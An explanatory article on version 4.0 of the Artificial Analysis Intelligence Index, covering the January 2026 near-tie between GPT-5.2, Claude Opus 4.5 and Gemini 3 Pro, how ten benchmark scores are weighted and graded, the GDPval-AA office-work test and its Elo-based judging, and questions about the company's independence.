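# The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.0 and its three-way tie

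## What Artificial Analysis released in January 2026

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a score from 0 to 100 for the ability of a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The San Francisco company Artificial Analysis runs each model through a set of tests and averages the results. Developers and businesses use the score to choose between models.

The company released version 4.0 of the index on Monday 5 January 2026. The date comes from VentureBeat, which gives the weekday, and Ground News' *Artificial Analysis Rejigs Intelligence Index* (2026), which records that Linux-Magazin had the story by Wednesday 7 January. Models from three rival companies were almost level at the top. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a...* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 50, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5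 scored 49 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 48. Those gaps are about as wide as the index's stated margin of error of one point either way.

Each score is for a model at one setting. GPT-5.2 ran at "xhigh", its highest level of reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 ran with reasoning on, and the preview version of Gemini 3 Pro ran with reasoning set to "high". GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 42, the highest of any model with open weights (parameters that anyone can download).

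Some accounts give GPT-5.2 a score of 51, including Linux-Magazin and *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from the online-education company DeepLearning.AI. That article and VentureBeat also differ slightly on several component scores. GPT-5.2's score may have been close to 50.5 and shifted slightly from day to day, rounding sometimes to 50 and sometimes to 51, but this is a guess.

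The previous version of the index also had a tie for first place. *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier* has GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both at 73. The top score was lower in January because the company had changed the tests, not because the models had become worse.

Version 4.0 combines ten tests, seven of them kept from the previous version. Artificial Analysis dropped three tests that AI companies had long cited in their marketing: MMLU-Pro, which asks general-knowledge questions; AIME 2025, which uses problems from a mathematics competition; and LiveCodeBench, which sets competition programming tasks. It added GDPval-AA, which has models produce documents and spreadsheets for 44 occupations; AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge and takes off points for wrong answers; and CritPt, which poses unpublished research problems in physics. The ten tests fall into four categories (agents,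 coding, scientific reasoning and general) that count equally towards the total.

### Some terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. In AIME 2025, for example, the problems have known answers, and a model's score is the share it gets right. Each benchmark covers one sort of ability, so a general ranking has to combine several into a composite index. Two models with the same total can still be good at different things. Artificial Analysis concedes that its index may not suit every use, but calls it "a more useful synthesis comparison between language models than any other metric".

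A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. The DeepLearning.AI article gives scores for two of the tests that the company dropped. Gemini 3 Pro had reached 90.1% on MMLU-Pro, and on AIME 2025 GPT-5.2 scored 96.88% and Gemini 3 Pro 96.68%, a gap too small to help a buyer choose between them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, finds that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate in months.

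High scores may also result from contamination, which is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model can recall an answer that it appears to work out. The same article names contamination as one possible reason for the near-perfect results. Another is that researchers may tune their models towards well-known tests, consciously or not. Outsiders cannot easily rule out either possibility, because the developers of the leading models do not publish their training data.

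An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or web search. Older benchmarks mostly tested models on single questions and graded the replies. An agent might open a file, run a program, read the error message, correct the program and run it again, and it is graded on what it has produced by the end. Artificial Analysis's *State of AI* report for the end of 2025 describes that year as the one in which AI use shifted from single queries to agent tasks, led by coding. These tasks make up a quarter of the new index's weight.

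Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model thinks before it answers. The thinking is text that the model generates, and customers pay for it by the token, the word fragment in which models read and write. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reports that at medium effort the model matched the best result of its smaller predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a benchmark of software repairs while using 76% fewer output tokens. At its highest effort, it beat that result by 4.3 percentage points and used 48% fewer tokens. A model's score and the cost of running it therefore both depend on the effort setting.

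The top three models in version 4.0 differed much more in testing cost than in score. The Decoder reported that running the whole index cost $2,322 for GPT-5.2 at xhigh, $1,510 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $988 for Gemini 3 Pro. First-place GPT-5.2 cost more than twice as much to test as Gemini 3 Pro, which scored two points lower.

### The three models

All three models were less than seven weeks old when the new version came out. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in preview on 18 November 2025. *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025) stressed its reasoning and its handling of images and video as well as text. Anthropic followed on 24 November with Claude Opus 4.5, which it presented as the best model in the world for coding, agents and operating a computer. According to VentureBeat, Google's release prompted what OpenAI called a "code red" effort to improve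 ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (OpenAI, 2025) presented it as a model for professional work and introduced xhigh, the setting that put GPT-5.2 in first place, as a fifth level of reasoning effort for tasks where quality matters most.

Newer models have since superseded all of them. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.2* page marks the model as deprecated and recommends a successor. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that the company notified developers on 23 November 2026 that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5. Google has moved on by a generation, to models such as Gemini 4 Neon, which Artificial Analysis (2026) has also covered. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* ranks the model 65th of 248 on the research group's own composite index, down from second of 148 on the day of its release.

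### The company

Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron started Artificial Analysis as a side project in 2023, as they recounted in Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), a podcast interview from the same month as the release. Hill-Smith was building a research assistant program for lawyers that processed each request in several stages, and he needed to find the cheapest adequate model for each stage. Few people were comparing models independently, and he knew of nobody who was weighing accuracy against speed and cost. The two men built a website that did, launched it in January 2024 and kept their other work for a while. They paid for the testing themselves, spending a few hundred dollars in total.

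By the time of the interview, they employed just over 20 people. Hill-Smith, a former McKinsey consultant, is chief executive, and Cameron, who was a strategy consultant on data centers, runs the product side. The company has raised $3.5 million, according to its listing on the recruitment site Standout, *Artificial Analysis*.

The founders decided early on against using the scores that AI labs publish for their own models. They judged that those scores were not comparable, because each lab prompts its model in its own way, and the wording can change a score by a few points. Hill-Smith's example is Gemini 1.0 Ultra, an earlier Google model. To report a higher score than OpenAI's GPT-4 on the knowledge test MMLU, Google gave the model 32 worked examples for each topic before asking the questions. The model did achieve that score, but under conditions that no rival had shared and few users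 would reproduce.

The announcements of late 2025 contain milder cases. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 scored 98.7% on the telecom part of τ²-bench, a customer support simulation that is also one of the ten tests in the index, and explains that it added a short, generally helpful instruction "to boost performance". It also reports a score of 100% for GPT-5.2 on AIME 2025, while the DeepLearning.AI article gives 96.88%. OpenAI discloses that it tested in a research environment whose output may differ slightly from that of the public product. Even with these disclosures, readers comparing its figures with Google's or Anthropic's cannot correct for the differences in testing.

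Artificial Analysis sends identical prompts to every model, but it must still decide whether to count a right answer given in the wrong format. Scores on a short multiple-choice test can vary considerably between runs, so the company repeats its tests until the average stabilizes. Cameron said that the testing costs listed on the website assume a single run, and that the company actually spends much more.

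### How independent it is

Artificial Analysis can spend thousands of dollars testing a single model, and some of its income comes from companies that build AI. Its public website is free. Artificial Analysis' *Access the world's leading insights on AI* offers subscriptions to data and reports at $417 a month for one user, with negotiated prices for large organizations. The company also sells private tests, and Cameron confirmed that AI companies are among the buyers. Its page for business customers invites model labs to ask about "private benchmarking and launch support". The *State of AI* report describes the launch product as a way to strengthen a release with "trusted performance metrics, brand assets, and independent validation". A lab can therefore be a paying customer when it releases a model, which is when its place in the ranking matters most to it.

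The company's investors also bear on its independence. The backers Artificial Analysis lists include Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross, Adam D'Angelo and Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded DeepLearning.AI. The recruitment listing connects Friedman with Meta, Ng with Amazon and D'Angelo with OpenAI, all of which make language models. DeepLearning.AI disclosed Ng's stake in its article on version 4.0. Shawn Wang, known as swyx, is also an investor, and he conducted the Latent Space interview, in which the founders gave the fullest account of the company's independence. The friendly setting doesn't make their account false, but they were talking to one of their own investors.

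Under the company's rules, providers cannot pay for results, changes in method or a place on the website. Hill-Smith defended this on commercial grounds in the interview, saying that the data would be useless to everyone, including paying customers, if the tests were not independent.

Labs sometimes give Artificial Analysis early access to a model through a private endpoint (an endpoint is a hosted copy of a model, reached over the internet). Artificial Analysis cannot see what runs behind it, so a lab could put a stronger or more expensive version there than the one it later sells, and get a score that doesn't reflect what customers receive. The company guards against this with what it calls a mystery shopper policy. It registers accounts that don't use its own domain name, buys access like any other customer and reruns its intelligence and speed tests without the lab knowing who is asking.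 It tells labs about the policy in advance. According to Hill-Smith, none has objected, since each wants to be sure that its competitors cannot cheat either.

This is a sensible defense against one particular fraud. The rule on payment is harder to judge because outsiders can't verify it. The logos on the company's website belong to organizations that have cited its work, and don't show which ones buy its services. When the interviewer asked whether labs discount the cost of testing, the transcript has only the words "there is a mix" before the conversation moves on, and it is unclear who said them.

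Private testing carries a risk even if money doesn't influence published scores, because a lab that can measure several versions of a model before launch can release whichever scores best. The paper "The Leaderboard Illusion" accused Chatbot Arena, a rival ranking based on users' votes, of giving selected developers preferential access to testing before release. Chatbot Arena's operator, LMArena, rejected the charge in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, saying that any developer could submit as many private variants as capacity allowed and that large labs submitted more because they built more. Artificial Analysis uses a different method, and the dispute is not evidence against it. But a lab that can afford repeated private tests has a similar advantage under either system.

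Testing through a secret account also cannot reveal whether a model's makers have tuned it to the tests, because every customer receives the same tuned model. Hill-Smith considers this the largest problem, though he does not regard it as cheating. Labs work on whatever people measure. He said this is how models became exceptional at competition mathematics, and that only part of that skill carries over to the work users want done. The only remedy he sees is to keep building new tests, which was the aim of version 4.0.

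Artificial Analysis has a good deal of discretion over how it builds the index. GDPval-AA uses a dataset from OpenAI and Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the grader, so the test relies on two of the companies it helps to rank. Hill-Smith also said that Artificial Analysis would partner with leading companies on further benchmarks, which he thought acceptable with proper disclosure. Among the new tests, GPT-5.2 led on GDPval-AA and CritPt, while Gemini 3 Pro led on AA-Omniscience. The top three models are only a point apart, so a different but equally honest choice of tests or weights could have put another model first.

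## How ten test scores become one number

The Intelligence Index is a weighted average. Artificial Analysis puts a model's score on each test on a scale from 0 to 100, multiplies it by the test's weight and adds up the results:

Index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₀s₁₀

Here s is the score on a test, w is its weight, and the ten weights add up to 1. The tests fall into four categories, each of which counted for 25% in version 4.0, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Each category's 25% is divided among its tests in fractions such as two thirds and one third, so a test with a two-thirds share has a weight of 16.7%.

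| Category | Test | Tasks | Repeats | Scoring rule | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | GDPval-AA (office work) | 220 | – | Elo rating from blind comparisons, converted to index points | 16.7% |
| Agents | τ²-Bench Telecom (customer support) | 114 | 3 | Whether the customer's problem is fixed at the end | 8.3% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench Hard (command-line tasks) | 44 | 3 | Automatic tests, all of which must pass | 16.7% |
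| Coding | SciCode (scientific programming) | – | – | Share of sub-problems solved | 8.3% |
| General | AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 6,000 | – | Half accuracy, half avoidance of false answers | 12.5% |
| General | AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 100 | – | Equality checker | 6.25% |
| General | IFBench (following precise instructions) | 294 | 5 | Fixed rules | 6.25% |
| Scientific Reasoning | Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 2,158 | – | Equality checker | 12.5% |
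| Scientific Reasoning | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 198 | – | Match with the correct letter | 6.25% |
| Scientific Reasoning | CritPt (research physics) | 70 | 5 | The test's own grading server | 6.25% |

A dash means the company's current page does not give that number for an older test. A March 2026 copy of Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* lists the same ten tests and gives the figure of 220 tasks for GDPval-AA.

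Some of the weights in the table are reconstructed, because the methodology page now describes version 5.0.1 and keeps only the category totals for 4.0. VentureBeat reported at the launch that the two halves of AA-Omniscience counted for 6.25% each. Most of the other weights can be checked against the full list that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in June for version 4.1. That version cut Coding and Scientific Reasoning from 25% to 24% each, and its weights in those two categories are exactly the ones in the table multiplied by 24/25. AA-LCR fits the same pattern. The split between GDPval-AA and τ²-Bench Telecom is less certain, because version 4.1 enlarged the Agents category and changed the proportions inside it. The most likely ratio is two to one, as in Coding.

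### One question, from prompt to score

For a chemistry question from GPQA Diamond, the prompt contains the question, four options labeled A to D and an instruction to finish with a line such as "Answer: A". It contains no worked examples. This approach, called zero-shot prompting, is closer to how people normally use a chatbot. Artificial Analysis wrote this prompt after trying alternatives. For Humanity's Last Exam and SciCode, it uses the prompts that the tests' creators wrote.

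The company also sets the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each token. At 0 a model always picks the most probable token, and at higher values it sometimes picks less probable ones. Artificial Analysis uses 0 for models that answer without reasoning first and 0.6 for reasoning models, unless the developer recommends something else. The top three models all ran with reasoning on, and a reasoning model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next.

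The company also limits output to 16,384 tokens for models without reasoning, or to the model's own maximum if that is lower. A reasoning model gets the maximum its developer allows, because its reasoning tokens count toward the same limit as its answer. The company says it tests all models under identical conditions. This is true of the prompts, but temperature and output length can differ because both depend partly on what the developer recommends or permits.

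If a model returns no answer, for instance because a server is down, the testing software tries again up to 30 times. If every attempt fails, a staff member reviews the question, and Artificial Analysis does not publish results affected by persistent failures. A proprietary model can still lose points if every service that offers it blocks a particular question. The company says this effect is not material.

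A script extracts the answer from each response. If the response is a single letter, the script takes it. Otherwise it searches for the word "Answer", a colon and a capital letter, ignoring any bold or italic formatting around them. If that fails, it tries eight other patterns in turn, including a letter in a mathematical box and a phrase like "answer is B". When a pattern occurs more than once, the script takes the last match, so a model that corrects itself is graded on its final choice. The last few patterns could pick up a stray capital letter, but the script never reaches them if the model follows the instructions.

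In the Latent Space interview, Hill-Smith said that whether to forgive a badly formatted answer depends on what the test is for. A test of scientific reasoning, for example, should not also test formatting. He added that this is now less of a problem, because current models usually give the answer in the requested form and a simple pattern search is enough to find it.

Many answers in Humanity's Last Exam are numbers, names or formulas that can be written in several ways, so the company can't grade them by matching letters. For this test and AA-LCR, it uses an equality checker, a language model that decides whether the response and the official answer mean the same thing. The checker for Humanity's Last Exam receives the question, the response and the official answer. It must extract the final answer from the response, compare it with the official one and reply "yes" or "no". It must not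 solve the problem itself or argue for a different answer. Numerical answers may be off by a small margin.

During version 4.0, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o checked answers to Humanity's Last Exam, and a model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family checked answers to AA-LCR. GPT-4o was far weaker than the models it graded, but comparing two answers is much easier than finding one, so a weaker model can grade them, though not perfectly. In August 2026 the company switched both tests, along with AA-Omniscience, to the newer GPT-5.6 Luna. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that more robust grading raised scores slightly and that the rankings stayed largely the same. The old graders had probably rejected some correct answers, at similar rates for most models.

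The remaining step is to turn right and wrong answers into a percentage. The usual measure is pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves on its first attempt. Where the company runs a test several times, it averages over all the runs:

pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k

Each p is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for an incorrect one, and k is the total number of attempts across all runs. IFBench has 294 questions and five repeats, so k is 1,470. A model that answers one of these questions correctly in three of the five runs gets 0.6 of a point for it. Repeating a test makes the average more stable, but doesn't give the model extra chances to find the answer, as it would if one correct run were enough.

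Pass@1 does not measure consistency. A model that always answers the same 60% of questions correctly and fails the rest gets the same score as one that answers each question correctly in 60% of its attempts. The difference matters to people who rely on the answers, because the first model's failures are predictable, while the second can fail on any question. Version 4.0 of the index does not require a model to answer a question correctly every time, but Artificial Analysis's separate data analysis test, AA-AnalystAgent, counts a question only if the model gets it right in all five attempts. On that test's measure, the first model would still score 60%, while the second would score about 8% if its attempts were independent.

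### What a weight does

Ten more points on Terminal-Bench Hard add 1.67 points to the index, while ten more on GPQA Diamond add only 0.6. A model can therefore gain one index point by solving about three more of Terminal-Bench Hard's 44 tasks, but on GPQA Diamond it would have to answer about 32 more of the 198 questions correctly. The difference matters because GPT-5.2's score of 50 or 51 put it only two or three points ahead of third-placed Gemini 3 Pro in January.

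How much each task counts therefore depends on the number of tasks in its test as well as the test's weight. A single Terminal-Bench Hard task, solved in every run, adds 0.38 points to the index, as much as 12 questions from GPQA Diamond or 65 from Humanity's Last Exam. A long command-line task may well reveal more about a model than one exam question. But with so few tasks, the result depends more on which ones are in the test.

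A test's weight also has little effect if all models get similar scores on it. When version 4.0 came out, GPT-5.2 had the best CritPt score, between 11% and 12%, and several models had solved nothing. CritPt could therefore separate two models by at most about 0.7 index points, although it accounts for 6.25 of the 100. GPT-5.2's lead of seven percentage points over Claude Opus 4.5 on this test was worth 0.4 index points. If CritPt scores spread out as models improve, the test will affect the ranking more, even at the same weight.

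The index combines shares of questions answered correctly, shares of programming sub-problems solved, a converted Elo rating and a rate of avoiding false answers, so a score of 50 does not mean that a model gets half of its tasks right. The score is only useful for comparing models within one version of the index.

### Choices built into the average

Giving each category a quarter of the weight is simple, but it is a judgement about what matters. Nothing about language models makes scientific reasoning exactly as important as coding. Within months, Artificial Analysis raised Agents to 34% and cut General to 18% in version 4.1, then returned to four equal shares in version 5.0.

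How the tests are grouped into categories is also a choice. Terminal-Bench Hard belongs to Coding, but models work through its tasks as agents, giving commands and reacting to the results. Together with GDPval-AA and τ²-Bench Telecom, it brings the weight of agent tests to about 42% of the index, compared with 25% for the Agents category alone.

*One Capability or Many?* (2026) examines how twelve benchmarks run by Artificial Analysis group together. It uses factor analysis, a statistical method for finding sets of tests whose scores tend to rise and fall together. It finds three underlying factors and calculates each test's loading on each one. A loading near 1 means that the test follows that factor closely, and one near 0 means that it hardly does.

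The three factors don't match the company's categories. GPQA Diamond (loading 0.95), from Scientific Reasoning, shares a factor with IFBench (0.86) and AA-LCR (0.67), both from General. AA-Omniscience (0.69), also from General, shares another with Terminal-Bench Hard (0.82), from Coding. CritPt (0.99) is nearly alone on the third, and Humanity's Last Exam is spread over all three. These groups have very unequal weights in the index, with 29% for Terminal-Bench Hard and AA-Omniscience together, 19% for GPQA Diamond, IFBench and AA-LCR together, and 6% for CritPt.

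These figures make it harder to treat "Scientific Reasoning" as a single ability that a category score measures, but they do not prove that the categories are wrong. A buyer may reasonably want to see all the science tests in one place, whether or not their scores are correlated. The factors may also be correlated, in which case models that do well on one would tend to do well on the rest. One loading is 1.01, and values above 1 usually occur only when the method allows for such correlations.

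An average also lets strength in one test make up for weakness in another, and the same can happen within a single test, as AA-Omniscience shows. Gemini 3 Pro answered 54% of the questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 43%, which gives Gemini a lead of 0.7 index points. But Gemini's hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, was 88%, against 58% for Claude. That difference gives Claude 1.9 points, so overall Claude gets 1.2 more index points from the test than Gemini. Gemini still leads on the test's own headline score, which weighs right and wrong answers differently and is not part of the index.

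Whether this trade is fair depends on the use. A law firm may reject any model that often invents answers, however much it knows, and a weighted average cannot express that requirement. Other formulas, such as the geometric mean, come closer because they penalize uneven scores. If one model scores 50 in all four categories and another scores 80, 60, 40 and 20, both have an ordinary average of 50. The geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together, is 50 for the first model and about 44 for the second. By using the ordinary average, Artificial Analysis has in effect chosen not to penalize unevenness.

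Version 4.0 covered only text in English, and Artificial Analysis measured images, speech and other languages separately. The index used 2,158 text questions from the full set of 2,500 in Humanity's Last Exam. Gemini 3 Pro's ability to handle images and video could not raise its score. A company that wants to read scanned forms or answer customers in Swahili learns little about those tasks from the index. The separate Multilingual Index now covers 16 languages, including Swahili.

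### One number or several

Hill-Smith of Artificial Analysis told Latent Space that the index was the "best single number" for how smart models are, and that the website has its other charts because one number is not enough. He was talking about version 3, but the same argument applies to version 4.0.

A single total helps buyers compare the hundreds of models on the market, since few can study ten results for each. Averaging also evens out some of the chance variation in the separate tests. And the total is harder to inflate than a single test score, because a developer would have to tune a model to several tests.

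*Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) compares ways of predicting results on fourteen benchmarks, including the index, using data on 605 model configurations downloaded from Artificial Analysis in September 2026. It separates a model's level, meaning how well it does in general, from its profile, the pattern of its strengths and weaknesses. On scales where higher is better, the index scored 0.883 for level and 0.351 for profile. The comparison somewhat favors the index, because some of the benchmarks were among its own ingredients, and it concerns a later version than 4.0. Still, the gap is large, as one would expect from any total, since a total reflects how strong a model is overall but is a poor guide to what it is strong at.

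Profiles matter because language models have uneven abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores AI systems in ten areas of cognition, such as reasoning, memory and perception, taken from a leading theory of human intelligence. It describes the resulting profile as "jagged". A person's high score in one area is often a fair guide to their scores in the others, but a current model's high score is a less reliable guide.

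VentureBeat suggested that companies with a specific use in mind look at the category scores as well as the total. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* pointed out that the leaders had close overall scores but differed clearly in a few areas, such as hallucination and producing documents. For version 5.0, the researcher Sebastian Raschka copies the total from Artificial Analysis and keeps a profile of the four categories beside it to compare models' strengths.

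*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) replaces the company's total with a different single number. Its analysis requires a measure of ability that stays comparable over several years, but the index's scale changes whenever the company revises the tests. The paper instead uses the separate test results for 785 model versions to fit an item-response model, a technique from educational testing. This technique estimates the properties of the tests and the ability of the test-takers together, so results from different sets of tests can share one scale, with zero set at GPT-4o as of May 2024. It avoids choosing weights by hand, but it assumes that a single ability lies behind all the scores, which the factor analysis calls into question.

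Artificial Analysis has since added separate indexes for fields such as law, medicine and finance. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes the set of weighted capabilities behind each one. A law firm can therefore start from weights that the company chose for legal work, but a firm with unusual needs would have to choose its own weights for the individual tests.

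## GDPval-AA, the test of professional office work

In GDPval-AA, which made up a sixth of the index in version 4.0, models do office work and submit the finished files, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Such work has no answer key, so a language model compares the files from two models and picks the better set. The tasks come from OpenAI, and Artificial Analysis designed its own method for running and grading them.

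### OpenAI's tasks

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is designed to measure how well AI models do economically valuable work. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. The occupations chosen in each sector consist mainly of digital tasks and have the highest total earnings. Their workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

People from these occupations wrote the tasks based on their own work. They had at least four years of experience, and 14 on average. OpenAI screened them with a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the expert's own finished work. Reviewers checked each task at least three times, and the experts revised it between reviews. An average task takes an expert about seven hours. The full set has 1,320 tasks. OpenAI has published 220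 of them, five for each occupation, and Artificial Analysis uses these.

One task, which Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces in full, is a job for an audio and video technician. A touring band needs a stage plot, a one-page drawing that shows each venue where to put the musicians and their equipment. The two main singers listen through earpieces, so the signal from each of their microphones must go to both the earpiece and the venue's sound desk. The drummer also sings, but wants a floor loudspeaker at about the ten o'clock position. The bass player also plays accordion and acoustic guitar, which each need their own connection box. The drawing must be a landscape PDF with icons for all the equipment, numbered lists of inputs and outputs at the top, and the front of the stage at the bottom.

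A model can easily put the bass player on the wrong side of the drawing, and a casual reader would miss the mistake. The bass player stands stage right, which is to the right of a performer facing the audience. With the front of the stage at the bottom of the page, that is the left side of the drawing. Even a good-looking plot would be wrong if it put the bass player on the right, and the venue's crew would set up the equipment on the wrong side.

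OpenAI's graders were also experts in the relevant occupation. They saw the request and the reference files, then ranked two or more unlabeled pieces of work, one of them by the human expert. The comparison was not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

OpenAI's best-known figure for GPT-5.2 comes from GDPval. The company said the model beat or tied professionals on 70.9% of tasks, VentureBeat reported. The best model in the original paper, Claude Opus 4.1, did so on 47.6%. Because the figure counts ties as successes, GPT-5.2's share of outright wins was probably lower. The figure also doesn't measure how much of a professional's job GPT-5.2 could take over, because the tasks come with complete instructions, and office work often includes working out what the client wants. When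 Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data in the reference files, GPT-5 did worse.

### How a model does the work

OpenAI's procedure is too slow for a company that tests hundreds of models. Three people graded each of three attempts at every task, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model, each taking over an hour on average. Artificial Analysis automated the grading and built its own harness, the software that gives an agent its tools, instructions and limits during a test. The harness is called Stirrup, and anyone can inspect and reuse its code.

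For each task, Stirrup starts a sandbox, an isolated Linux computer with common office and programming software, and copies in the reference files. The model then works in turns, writing one message per turn. A message may include requests to use tools, which Stirrup runs before returning the results. For the stage plot, a model might write a program that draws the stage, run it, look at the picture and move a label that covers a microphone. The model cannot ask anyone for clarification.

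The main tool runs commands and code in the sandbox. Others search the web, fetch the text of a web page and, for models that can process images, display a picture. When the model has finished, it calls one last tool with a short summary and a list of the files to submit.

In version 4.0 of the index, a model had up to 100 turns for each task. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did best on tasks that take an expert less than two hours, and that their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. A turn limit can make long tasks even harder by cutting off a model that is still making progress. Artificial Analysis raised the limit to 250 in June 2026, when it introduced GDPval-AA v2.

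A long task can also fill the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Under the current rules, once a model has used more than 70% of the window, Stirrup prompts it to summarize its progress and the remaining steps. Stirrup then clears the earlier turns, and the model continues from the summary.

### From comparisons to a rating

The judge receives the task, the reference files and two models' submissions, which the software randomly labels A and B. It receives documents as both text and images, so it can consider their layout. In version 4.0, the judge was Gemini 3 Pro. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* explains that it could declare a win, a loss or a tie.

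Artificial Analysis's leaderboard of March 2026 had 293 entries. Comparing every pair on 220 tasks would take more than nine million judgments, so the company compares only a sample. In the current procedure, it first matches each model with a wide range of opponents to get a rough rating. It then favors opponents with similar ratings, because a match with a nearly certain winner yields little information.

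A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the results into ratings. It assumes that the chance of model A beating model B depends only on the difference between their ratings, R_A and R_B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

This is the scale of Elo ratings in chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The software looks for the ratings that make the observed results most likely, counting a tie as half a win for each side. Only the differences between ratings matter, so the company has to fix one rating by hand. In March it set GPT-5.1 without reasoning at 1000.

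VentureBeat's launch ratings were 1442 for GPT-5.2 and 1403 for Claude Opus 4.5, a difference of 39 points:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.799) ≈ 0.56

The judge would therefore prefer GPT-5.2's work in about 56% of comparisons, if ties are split evenly. However, Claude received the 1403 rating without reasoning, while the version that scored 49 on the index had reasoning on. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* gives ratings of 1428 for GPT-5.2 and 1399 for Claude, probably with reasoning, which imply a 54% win rate for GPT-5.2.

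Neither article gives a rating for Gemini 3 Pro. An undated third-party table, *GDPval leaderboard*, lists it at 1206, with a margin of error of ±43 points. At that rating, it would lose to GPT-5.2 in about 80% of comparisons. Two archived leaderboards from Artificial Analysis show how the ratings changed after the launch.

| Model | Around launch | 18 March 2026 | 3 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
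| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 1442 | 1462 | 1467 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (without reasoning) | 1403 | 1416 | 1419 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (with reasoning) | 1399 | 1400 | 1452 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (high) | 1206 | 1201 | 1184 |

The March and June ratings have margins of error of roughly 20 to 35 points, so GPT-5.2's lead over Claude with reasoning is uncertain. By June, that lead had shrunk to 15 points. Gemini 3 Pro was clearly behind both throughout.

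A single rating also hides differences between kinds of work. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the formula predicts that A will beat C 69% of the time. Real results may differ, because C might be weak at most tasks but good at the kind of spreadsheet that A gets wrong.

### From a rating to index points

A model's rating can change even when the model stays the same, because the software refits all the ratings together as new models and comparisons come in. If the index used these live ratings, a model's total could change whenever a competitor released a new model. Artificial Analysis therefore freezes a model's rating for the index when it adds the model, and only the rating on the separate leaderboard keeps changing.

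Freezing also preserves any error in the first estimate. Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning gained about 50 points on the leaderboard between January and June, but this didn't raise its index score. The gain would have added about 0.4 index points at the conversion rate described below.

systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, an article on a reference site, gives the formula that converts a frozen v2 rating into a test score:

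Score = 100 × (Elo − 500) / 2000

The result is limited to a range of 0 to 100, so a rating of 500 or less scores 0 and a rating of 2500 or more scores 100. Artificial Analysis's methodology page now gives the same formula for AA-Briefcase, the test that has taken over much of GDPval-AA's role.

Version 4.0 very probably used this formula too. *Gemini Takes the Lead*, an article about Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from the time of version 4.0, gives GDPval-AA results of 57% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 45% for GLM-5 and 40% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The formula converts their March leaderboard ratings of 1633, 1408 and 1316 to 56.7%, 45.4% and 40.8%. The first two match after rounding. The third is less than a point off, which a slightly lower rating at the time of the article would explain. The leaderboard also lists two models at exactly 500 with no margin of error. These look like minimum scores that the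 company assigned, which would fit a scale that starts at 500.

With this formula, GPT-5.2's rating of 1442 becomes a score of 47.1 and Claude's 1403 becomes 45.2. The test has a weight of 16.7%, so this difference of about two points becomes 0.33 points on the index. Using the ratings of 1428 and 1399 instead gives 0.24 points.

GPT-5.2's lead over Gemini 3 Pro affected the index much more. The gap of 236 rating points added almost two index points, and GPT-5.2's total was only two or three points higher than Gemini's. The two models were nearly level on the other nine tests combined.

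### Whether the judge favors its own family

Gemini 3 Pro graded its own work as well as that of other models. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in 2024 that language models used as evaluators recognize and favor their own output, and Patwardhan and colleagues cite that work. The founders of Artificial Analysis said in the Latent Space interview that they had tested Gemini 3 Pro extensively as a judge and found no such bias.

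The ratings suggest that Gemini 3 Pro, the judge, has no large bias toward itself. It came 32nd on the March leaderboard, more than 250 points behind GPT-5.2. It may still have favored itself slightly, in which case its true rating was even lower.

In v2, Artificial Analysis replaced the single judge with a panel of three. The current members are OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The software picks one of them for each comparison instead of having all three vote, so each judge's bias affects only some of the results. When a task includes audio or video, the software always picks the Gemini model, so those tasks still have only one judge.

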